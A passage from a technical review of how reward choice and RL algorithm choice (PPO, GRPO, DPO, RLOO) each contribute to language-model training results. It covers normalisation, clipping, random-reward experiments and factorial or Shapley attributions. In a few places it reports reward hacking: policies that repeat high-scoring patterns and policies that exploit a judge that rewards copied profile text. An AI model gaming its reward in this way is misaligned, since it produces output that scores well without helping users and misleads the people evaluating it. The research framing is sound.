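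Such differences can arise without anyone choosing them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other. A more confident reward model therefore produces larger gaps, which make the penalty weaker relative to the reward. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, with $\beta=0.05$ throughout. On the validation data, the scores had an average standard deviation of 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-parameter ones. On the smaller models' score scale, the effective $\beta$ for the larger ones was about 0.036. Ai2's verifiable reward was 10 for a correct answer, so $\beta=0.05$ there was equivalent to $\beta=0.005$ with a reward of 1.

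### What normalisation fixes

The usual remedy is to subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation. If the trainer does this before subtracting the KL penalty, the constant $c$ cancels out, and a given $\beta$ has the same effect even if the reward is multiplied by ten.

The result still depends on the policy. Maximising $r/\sigma-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, is the same as maximising $r-\beta\sigma D_{\text{KL}}$. If the trainer keeps recomputing $\sigma$ and the policy's outputs become more alike, $\sigma$ shrinks and the KL penalty weakens. For a right-or-wrong reward with success rate $p$, the normalised gap between a correct and a wrong answer is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

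PPO programs often include the penalty in the reward before normalising it, as Huang and colleagues' does. An optional step called whitening then divides the combined rewards by their standard deviation. This scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. A reward three times as large still counts three times as much relative to the penalty, and the gap between 7 and 400 remains. Whitening the advantages, which PPO programs also commonly do, has the same limitation.

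If $\beta$ is zero, whitening the advantages removes the effect of scale on the policy's update, but it can magnify noise. If 16 outputs to one prompt are equally good and their reward-model scores differ only through errors of about 0.01, GRPO's normalisation turns those errors into advantages of about 1, as large as those in a group with eight real successes and eight failures. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points to a related effect under right-or-wrong rewards. A lone correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$, against 1 in an evenly split group, and on a hard problem it may be a lucky guess. For example, if the policy reasons its way to the answer 2% of the time and guesses correctly in 5% of its other attempts, about 70% of its rewarded outputs are guesses.

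PPO usually whitens advantages over a whole batch, so a prompt whose rewards barely vary keeps tiny advantages relative to other prompts. Noise can still become a problem late in training, once the policy has learned most of what it can from the reward. More of the variation in the batch is then noise, but whitening keeps scaling the advantages to the same overall size.

Some programs also cap the normalised reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested a cap as tight as 0.3 standard deviations either side of the average. With a right-or-wrong reward, a cap like this mostly changes the size of the two values, and right and wrong outputs still get different scores. With a graded reward that has a bell-shaped spread, about 76% of outputs fall outside the cap, so most of them get one of two scores and much of the information in the reward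 is lost.

### Clipping and the critic

PPO clips the probability ratio $\rho_t$, which starts at 1 for every batch. If the trainer takes only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect. With several steps, tokens with large advantages tend to reach the clipping limit sooner than tokens with small ones. Clipping can therefore remove more of the update when a reward produces rare but large advantages than when it produces many moderate ones, even at the same $\epsilon$.

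Many PPO programs apply a second clip, measured in units of reward, to the critic's predictions. In Huang and colleagues' settings, moving a prediction more than 0.2 towards the observed outcome in one round does not reduce the critic's loss any further. For a reward between 0 and 1, 0.2 is a fifth of the range. Their one-billion-parameter reward models gave scores from about −5.5 to 8.3 on the validation data, so 0.2 was only 1.5% of that range. A critic trained on the wider range could need many more rounds to reach accurate predictions, and whitening the advantages afterwards does not correct those predictions.

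Rewards also differ in how predictable they are. If a reward model favours a certain style, the critic may predict the score after a sentence or two, and the advantages are then concentrated on the tokens that set the style. It can be much harder to predict whether a long calculation will end in the right number. A critic that predicts 0.5 until the last line assigns credit or blame to nearly every token, including those that had no influence on the result. With a random reward of 0 or 1, even a perfect critic can predict only 0.5.

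The critic's starting point may depend on the reward too. Huang and colleagues initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model, which they say can greatly improve the first updates. If the reward comes from a program that checks answers, there is no network to copy, so developers have to start the critic from something else or train a reward model just to initialize it.

Some constants depend on where the reward's zero point is. Huang and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that lacked an end-of-text token, as a penalty for running on. They first shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, which made −1 a reasonable penalty. Yet one finished summary they print scored −3.4, well below the score for not finishing. If the reward model were unshifted and its scores mostly fell below −1, this rule would teach the policy never to finish.

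### Shared settings or best settings?

All this makes "the effect of the reward" ambiguous. Let $h$ stand for the adjustable settings, such as $\beta$ and the learning rate. One experiment compares two rewards at the same settings, and another lets each reward have the settings that suit it best:

$$S(R_1,A,h)-S(R_2,A,h)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_h S(R_1,A,h)-\max_h S(R_2,A,h)$$

The answers can differ even when the rewards contain identical information. In the following invented example, the second reward is the first divided by 5, and training depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$:

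| | $\beta=0.002$ | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 55 | 61 | 70 | 64 |
| Same reward divided by 5 | 61 | 70 | 64 | 52 |

At $\beta=0.05$ the original reward leads by 6 points, and at $\beta=0.01$ it trails by 9. The scores are equal when each reward uses its best $\beta$. A researcher who tuned $\beta$ on the original reward and then reused 0.05 for both would have reported a 6-point advantage that comes entirely from the tuning.

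A developer who plans to put a new reward into an existing program, and has no money for further tuning, needs the first comparison. Supporting the claim that human preferences carry more useful information than AI judgements requires the second, with the same number of trial settings for each reward. Those settings should be chosen by their ground-truth results on separate prompts, because choosing them by the proxy's score would favour whichever setting exploits the proxy most.

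Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how far rewards can become fitted to one algorithm. In their small grid world, an agent must find water before it can eat, and its true performance is the number of time steps it spends fed. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action, while varying the discount factor and learning rate. They also compared PPO with two other deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Some rewards that worked well in one set-up worked badly in another, and the rankings of rewards by results were largely uncorrelated across set-ups.

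They then asked 30 experts to design a reward and choose an algorithm and settings for the same kind of task. In 68% of cases the reward was overfitted, meaning that some other reward did worse in the expert's chosen set-up but better across a wider range of set-ups. In a language-model comparison, anyone who spent months adjusting a reward to one PPO program runs the same risk. The grid world is tiny, though, and its rewards were hand-written numbers, so the lack of correlation may not carry over to learned or program-checked rewards.

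### Implementation details

The name "PPO" does not fully specify an algorithm. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues examined the small code-level changes that accompany PPO in practice. Zheng and colleagues summarise the result as showing that much of the improvement credited to PPO may have come from these changes. Engstrom's study predates the use of PPO in chatbots, and some of its lessons did not transfer to that setting.

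Zheng and colleagues tested such tricks on a seven-billion-parameter Chinese chat model in 2023. With basic PPO, the reward rose steadily and the training loss settled, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The policy had learned to repeat fixed patterns that earned high scores. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, which had mattered in Engstrom's experiments, made no visible difference. Various other changes made training converge, but only a penalty on KL divergence or on entropy (a measure of how varied the outputs are) kept it stable for long.

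A year later, Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 details that a faithful reproduction needed. One is to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the policy assigns slightly different probabilities to the same text each time, so PPO's ratio differs from 1 before any learning. Another detail, reward whitening, led to shorter summaries, which a GPT-3.5 judge preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference. A comparison of average win rates would therefore show a gap that came mostly from length.

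Huang and colleagues also repeated their whole procedure with four random seeds, using the same code and settings in every run but training a separate reward model for each seed. In two of the one-billion-parameter runs, the policy moved very far from its starting point, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and began to write sentences without spaces between the words. These runs had higher reward than the others even after the KL penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

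### Random rewards

The random-reward control can also show what the algorithm contributes by itself. If a coin flip decides the reward, the reward is independent of the output, and the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[r]\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}[r]\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. Individual runs still drift because each update contains noise, but the reward does not push them towards correct answers. Any systematic improvement must come from the update rule and how it interacts with the starting model.

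The improvements can be large. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several rewards, keeping everything else the same. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| An output earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 |
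| Its answer matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained a boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Changing the probability of a random reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% affected the speed of training but led to similar gains. At 0.1%, with 16 outputs per prompt, fewer than 2% of groups would contain any reward. But GRPO's normalisation gives a lone rewarded output an advantage of 3.87, which helps explain why even this probability worked. A probability of zero produced no change, as expected.

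Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models and sometimes made them worse.

*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) varied the algorithm instead, training the same Qwen model on the MATH dataset with four algorithms, including PPO. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, the critic-free algorithm of the Pythia experiment, and with REBEL, which fits differences in reward by regression. With PPO and GRPO, accuracy changed considerably, in either direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. So even if all four algorithms started from the same model and used the same correct reward, PPO and GRPO would add a change that didn't come from the reward.

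Oertell and colleagues attribute this to clipping and normalisation, which make PPO and GRPO deviate from the true gradient. To isolate the effect, they built a problem with only two actions, equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more probable at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not. The results on MATH are harder to interpret, because a rise with one seed and a fall with another could come from either a bias in the update or larger random steps.

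### Why do random rewards sometimes work?

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping was the cause. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 before clipping stopped its rise, which is impossible, but clipping can stop its fall at 0.72. Clipping can stop a rare token in both directions. Over many random increases and decreases, this asymmetry favours whatever the model already tends to do.

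Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. It wrote code on 65% of the problems and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues then disabled clipping in three different ways. Without clipping, the share of answers with code no longer rose, and accuracy did not reliably improve. Some unclipped runs with other seeds did reach high accuracy, so Shao and colleagues did not settle on an exact mechanism in their first version. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation.

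*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result with the same model, training data and main settings. In its runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the paper calculates that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

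That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs that improved without clipping, because under random rewards the large part is noise. It points in a different direction at every step and mostly cancels out, while even a small bias accumulates. After $n$ steps, the noise has grown roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ and a constant bias in proportion to $n$, so a 17-fold difference could vanish within about 300 steps, the length of Shao and colleagues' main runs.

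Chen and colleagues also show that an unbiased update can change a policy systematically. Without clipping, random rewards should on average make a policy more decisive between two options if each has a probability between about 18% and 82%, and less decisive if the probabilities are more lopsided. The effect is proportional to the square of the step size, so it doesn't show up in the average gradient. In their experiments, outputs became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in either case.

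They argue that strong models suffer less from random rewards because fewer of their outputs are wrong answers that a coin flip could reinforce. This fits their finding that a stronger Llama model gained while a smaller Qwen model did not. But random rewards give correct answers an average advantage of zero, so the argument better explains why a strong model loses little than why one gains.

Another possibility is that the Qwen models had already been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains largely to leaked benchmark problems, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. However, the second paper treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it sets out to show. Shao and colleagues'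 results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, partly support this explanation. The correct reward had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The low starting score may have exaggerated the gains as well. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4% from an irrelevant prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat such gains from prompting before anyone claims that it improves reasoning.

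Leaked answers cannot be the full explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used freshly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training. They trained two neighbouring versions on the same stored outputs with the same random rewards, 16 times each. One version came from the end of general pre-training, and the other had been trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more selective data.

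| Source of the stored outputs | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later version | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

In each row, both learners had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference between the columns. Something about the later version made it respond more. The prompt also affected the results. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

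The gains were erratic. When the later version learned from its own fresh outputs, it gained 26.8 points on average, but that average depended on four of the eight runs. Across twelve versions from the same phase of training, average changes ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

Whatever the cause, the model trained with answer-key rewards scored only 7.7 points higher than the model trained with coin-flip rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiment. That difference is the effect of the information in the reward for that algorithm, model and group of settings.

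## How can a gap be divided between reward and algorithm?

Suppose one developer trains a model with reward $R_1$ and algorithm $A_1$. Another starts from the same model but uses $R_2$ and $A_2$, and gets a higher score. Because both the reward and the algorithm changed, we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed. The usual remedy in experimental statistics is a factorial design, which here means also training the two missing combinations, $R_2$ with $A_1$ and $R_1$ with $A_2$, and keeping the prompts, compute and other conditions the same in all four runs.

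### The two-by-two design

With the other conditions $C$ fixed, the average score $S(R,A,C)$ shortens to $S(R,A)$. The four runs give two measurements of the reward's effect, one under each algorithm:

$$\Delta_R(A_1)=S(R_2,A_1)-S(R_1,A_1),\qquad \Delta_R(A_2)=S(R_2,A_2)-S(R_1,A_2)$$

They also give two measurements of the algorithm's effect, $\Delta_A(R_1)$ and $\Delta_A(R_2)$, one under each reward. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of changing the reward depends on the algorithm:

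$$I=\Delta_R(A_2)-\Delta_R(A_1)=\Delta_A(R_2)-\Delta_A(R_1)$$

If $I$ is zero, the gap between the two original systems is the reward effect plus the algorithm effect, and the reward effect is the same under either algorithm. If $I$ is positive, changing both the reward and the algorithm gains more than the sum of the gains from changing each alone, and if $I$ is negative, it gains less.

An experiment that keeps PPO fixed measures only one of these differences, $\Delta_R(\text{PPO})$. The result carries over to another algorithm only if the interaction is small, which the experiment cannot check. Between Zhang and colleagues' two versions of PPO, the interaction was 2.4 points on CMATH, larger than the reward's effect under ordinary PPO. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes the same limit in tests of AI agents. An agent's score depends on its language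 model and on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and controls when it stops. If every model is tested with the same harness, the resulting ranking holds only for that harness.

### A small interaction

In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran a two-by-two experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with two rewards. One gave credit only for a correct final answer. The other also gave credit for intermediate steps that passed automatic checks, such as whether cited evidence matched its source. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

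| Reward | PPO | GRPO | Gain from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 55.10 | 57.73 | 2.63 |
| Final answer and checks | 57.60 | 60.18 | 2.58 |
| Gain from the checks | 2.50 | 2.45 | |

GRPO with the checks beat PPO without them by 5.08 points. Adding the checks gained 2.50 points under PPO and 2.45 under GRPO, or 2.475 on average. Switching from PPO to GRPO gained 2.605 points on average, and the two averages add up to the whole gap. The interaction, which is the difference between the two reward effects, is only 0.05 points, so the order in which the factors change hardly matters.

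In this experiment, "algorithm" means only the method of calculating advantages, because both versions used the same clipped objective and differed in nothing else. The 2.6 points are therefore the combined effect of replacing PPO's critic with GRPO's group comparison and changing how advantages are scaled.

The estimated interaction is near zero, but the data are also compatible with an interaction of a point or two in either direction. Xu and colleagues used one random seed, and with 7,405 test questions, sampling error alone gives the interaction a standard error of roughly 1.1 points if the errors in the four scores are independent.

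### A large interaction

In an invented case, the same four runs might produce these scores:

| Reward | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 50 | 54 |
| Graded | 52 | 66 |

GRPO with the graded reward beats PPO with the right-or-wrong reward by 16 points. Starting from the weaker system, changing the reward first adds 2 points, and then changing the algorithm adds 14. In the opposite order, the algorithm adds 4 points and the reward adds 12. The reward's share of the gap is therefore an eighth in the first order and three quarters in the second. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they differ because each includes the 10-point interaction in the gain from whichever factor changes last.

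A common compromise is to average over the two orders. This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a coalition's winnings among its members:

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\big[\Delta_R(A_1)+\Delta_R(A_2)\big],\qquad \phi_A=\tfrac12\big[\Delta_A(R_1)+\Delta_A(R_2)\big]$$

Here $\phi_R$ is 7 and $\phi_A$ is 9. The two always add up to the gap, and nobody has to choose an order. Each factor gets half of the interaction.

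But the 7 points are only an average. A developer who adopts the graded reward gains 2 points with PPO and 12 with GRPO. The Shapley values also hide the interaction between reward and algorithm. If the top row were 50 and 59 and the bottom row 57 and 66, the Shapley values would still be 7 and 9, although the graded reward would then add exactly 7 points under either algorithm. A report of Shapley values should therefore include all four scores.

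The values also depend on what counts as one factor. Suppose a 12-point gain appears only when a developer changes the reward, the critic and the clipping rule together. If the critic and the clipping rule count as one factor, "the algorithm", the reward gets 6 points. If they count as two, the reward gets 4, even though the runs and their scores are the same.

### When the effect changes sign

Large interactions also occur in practice. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to play text adventure games in which the player picks up objects and opens containers. One reward gave credit only for completing the game, and two others also gave credit for intermediate progress. The table gives the percentage of games won.

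| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (completion only) | 41 | 35 |
| 2.89 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.17 | 58 | 55 |

RLOO with a reward every 2.89 steps won 14 points more than PPO with the completion reward. Changing the reward first loses 12 points, and then changing the algorithm gains 26. In the other order, changing the algorithm loses 6 points and changing the reward gains 20. Either factor can therefore look harmful or helpful, depending on the order. The Shapley values, which average the two orders, are 4 points for the reward and 10 for the algorithm, so they don't show that each change on its own made the original system worse.

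The interaction in this comparison is 32 points. Each score comes from only 100 test games, so the interaction has a standard error of about 10 points, not counting variation between training runs. The learning rate also differed between the algorithms, since the guide's default for RLOO was twice its default for PPO. Part of the apparent algorithm effect may therefore come from the learning rate.

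With the most frequent reward, the interaction nearly disappears. Moving from the completion reward to a reward every 1.17 steps gained 17 points under PPO and 20 under RLOO. The size of the interaction therefore depends on which two rewards and which two algorithms are compared, and a small interaction for one new reward doesn't guarantee a small one for the next.

The size of an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose a new reward raises success from 50% to 80% under one algorithm and from 80% to 94% under another. The gains are 30 and 14 percentage points, an interaction of −16. But the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1 in the first system and from 4:1 to about 16:1 in the second. Both roughly quadruple, so there's almost no interaction on a logarithmic scale of odds. Near the top of a benchmark, where there is little room for improvement, an interaction in percentage points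 may mean only that the second system started higher. If a reward harms one system and helps the other, however, no change of scale that preserves the order of the scores can remove the interaction.

### Grids with more rewards and algorithms

With more than two rewards or algorithms, researchers often summarise the grid by shares of variation. Each score is the sum of four parts:

$$S(R_i,A_j)=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{ij}$$

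The term $\mu$ is the average of the whole grid, $\alpha_i$ is how far the average for reward $i$ lies from $\mu$, and $\beta_j$ is the same for algorithm $j$. Whatever remains is the interaction, $\gamma_{ij}$. In a complete grid with equally many runs per cell, the squared deviations from $\mu$ add up neatly:

$$\sum_{i,j}\big(S(R_i,A_j)-\mu\big)^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i^2+\sum_{i,j}\beta_j^2+\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}^2$$

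Dividing each term on the right by the total gives the shares for reward, algorithm and interaction.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, applied this method to five language models, each run in five harnesses on medical tasks. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which let them separate chance from interaction. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. With only one run per combination, they could not have estimated chance separately, and the random differences would have been included in the other three shares.

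### Five datasets and two algorithms

An early grid for language-model training came from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tulu 2 13B, a model built on Llama 2, and trained it on five preference datasets. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on the dataset. The alternative was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model and, in this form, no new outputs from the policy. The scores are averages over six categories of benchmark:

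| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO | Gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

The grid average is 58.06. The squared deviations add up to about 43.1 for the datasets, 1.2 for the algorithms and 0.5 for the interaction. The datasets therefore account for 96% of the variation, the algorithms for 3% and the interaction for 1%.

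Because squaring gives large differences extra weight, these shares make the imbalance look greater than it is in points. UltraFeedback beat Chatbot Arena by 6.3 points on average and PPO beat DPO by 0.7, a ratio of about nine to one, while the ratio of the shares is 37 to one.

"Data" also covers more than the reward signal. The PPO runs took their prompts from the same dataset as the preferences, so the prompts changed along with the feedback. Chatbot Arena provided only 20,465 examples, against 60,908 for each of the others. And since DPO has no separate reward model, the algorithm effect includes the difference between learning from fresh outputs and learning from stored ones. (Using a larger reward model with UltraFeedback and PPO raised the overall average by only 0.6 points.)

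Averaging over benchmarks hides much of the algorithm's effect, because PPO's 2.9-point gain on coding nearly cancels its 2.5-point loss on truthfulness. On coding alone, the same calculation gives 43% for the data, 37% for the algorithm and 20% for their interaction. PPO's advantage on coding ranged from 0.5 points with Chatbot Arena to 6.6 with Nectar.

On safety, PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on average, but the advantage came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where the PPO model scored 79.4 and the DPO model 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points worse on average. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. If so, PPO may have learned less of that preference than DPO did, but its average advantage would be a poor guide to how it compares with DPO on a dataset without this problem.

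### Shares depend on the options

The 96% figure depends on which datasets and algorithms Ivison and colleagues chose. If the grid contained only StackExchange and HH-RLHF, the data share would be 80%, the algorithm share 13% and the interaction 7%. If they had replaced DPO with an algorithm that scored 5 points below PPO on every dataset, the data share would fall to 42% and the algorithm share would rise to 58%, even though the datasets would differ from one another as much as they do under PPO.

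Wang and colleagues' results show the same dependence in a real grid of models and harnesses. On questions about long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were included. With only three of the models, which were more alike, the ratio rose to 1.45, even though the harnesses and tasks were the same.

The choice of rewards matters just as much on HotpotQA. Xu and colleagues trained another model with GRPO on a reward that gave credit only for finding the right evidence, and it scored 47.27%, barely above the untrained model's 46.78%. If their two-by-two comparison had set this reward against the final-answer reward, the reward effect under GRPO would have been 10.46 points instead of 2.45. A researcher can make the reward look decisive by including a very bad one, or the algorithm by including a badly broken version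 of PPO.

For the same reason, a share taken from a whole grid does not apply to a gap between two particular systems. In Ivison and colleagues' grid, DPO with HH-RLHF scored 0.5 points higher than PPO with StackExchange. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, changing the data added 0.85 points and changing the algorithm subtracted 0.35. The algorithm offset about two fifths of the benefit from the data, far more than its 3% share of the variation would suggest. Differences in points between the relevant cells are more useful for explaining a particular gap than shares of variation. Shares are better suited to describing a set of options that a developer is choosing among.

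### Seventeen algorithms and two rewards

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger grid in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, comparing seventeen algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, DPO and several versions of REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. They trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models in more than 3,500 runs. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used two rewards: a learned reward model, and a rule that rewarded word overlap with a human-written summary and penalized length. A second task, giving helpful and harmless answers, used only a learned reward model because the word-overlap rule did not suit it.

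Spangher and colleagues report that five algorithms performed consistently well: DPO, IPO (a relative of DPO), REINFORCE, GRPO and a method that trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples. But they published the summarisation results under the rule only as charts, and calculated win rates only for models trained with learned rewards. Their evidence therefore supports a rough claim that similar algorithms did well under both rewards. It lacks the figures needed to calculate an interaction or check whether the exact ranking held.

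The best settings changed with the reward. On the summarisation task, the best learning rate or KL weight differed between the two rewards for 11 of the 16 algorithms with listed settings. PPO's best learning rate was ten times higher with the reward model than with the rule. With a single set of values for both rewards, the algorithms might have ranked differently.

Their win rates do allow a comparison between tasks. A seven-billion-parameter model judged whether each trained model's output was better than the output of the model it started from:

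| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| DQN | 35% | 42% |

Across all 18 rows of the full results, the rank correlation between the two tasks is about 0.7. Algorithms that did well on one task mostly did well on the other, but IPO fell from joint second to thirteenth. The starting model and prompts also changed with the task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. It does show that an algorithm's rank can depend heavily on the conditions, even when the overall ranking looks fairly stable. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, too few to distinguish algorithms a few points apart.

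### Missing combinations

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about both reward and algorithm without testing every combination of the two. *TIER* (2026) compared three algorithms, all with the same reward, for training a model to use software tools. All three eventually reached a high training reward, and the paper concludes that reward design, rather than the algorithm, drives performance. The runs suggest that the choice among those three algorithms mattered little in the end under that reward. However, the comparison cannot measure the reward's effect because the reward never changed. It also relied on training reward, which is only a proxy for performance.

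A more instructive case comes from LinkedIn, where Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, trained a model to suggest job searches based on members' profiles. An AI judge supplied the reward, and it sometimes gave high scores to text copied from the profile. They added a rule that gave the lowest possible reward to queries that copied a six-word sequence or a date range. Another AI judge then evaluated the results, on a scale from −1 to 1:

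| Reward | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 0.559 | 0.702 |
| AI judge with the copying rule | 0.706 | not run |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward design matters far more than the choice of algorithm. But in their results, switching from GRPO to REINFORCE++ gained 0.143, almost as much as the 0.147 gained by adding the rule. They counted differences of up to 0.03 as ties in their evaluation.

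How to divide the credit depends on the missing cell, REINFORCE++ with the rule. If the two improvements added up, it would score about 0.85. But the model trained with REINFORCE++ had not learned to copy, so the rule might have no effect and the score might stay at 0.702. In that case the interaction would be about −0.15, because either change would solve the same problem. Each factor's Shapley value would be about 0.07, half of what either change achieves alone. The observed scores fit a reward problem that only some algorithms exploit, but they do not show that one factor is more important than the other.

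Published systems make an even sparser grid, because each developer usually combines its own reward with its own algorithm. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) examined a similar problem in coding agents' results on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark ("scaffold" is another word for harness). The data included 93 models that appeared in only one scaffold and 39 scaffolds that appeared with only one model. For most of these runs, the division of credit between model and scaffold depended mainly on the statistical model's prior assumptions and little on the data.

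A smaller group of 10 models and 10 scaffolds had enough overlap for a better estimate. In that group, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. When the analysis left out the pairing term, the scaffold's share rose to 19%, because the analysis then attributed variation from particular pairings to the scaffold. Even with the term included, the 95% interval for the scaffold's share ran from 2% to 39%.

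## What happens when PPO is kept and only the reward changes?

An experiment that keeps PPO and changes only the reward measures how much the choice of reward matters under PPO. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with 17 reward models in *RewardBench 2*.

### Seventeen reward models

RewardBench 2 tests reward models. On most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model scores four responses, only one of them good, and gets credit if it scores that one highest. Guessing would earn 25%. Malik and colleagues wanted to know whether a high score predicts a good policy.

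Every PPO run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model that had been trained to imitate good answers but had not yet had any preference training. The runs used the same prompts, a standard learning rate and $\beta=0.05$. The final score is an average over nine benchmarks, taken at the best checkpoint found across several settings. The starting model scored 54.1, and a DPO model that Ai2 trained from the same start scored 60.3.

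| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

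The nine reward models in the top row differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The correlation between the two scores is −0.26. Even that 1.2-point difference may be mostly chance, since two of the nine have the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, and their policies ended 0.8 points apart.

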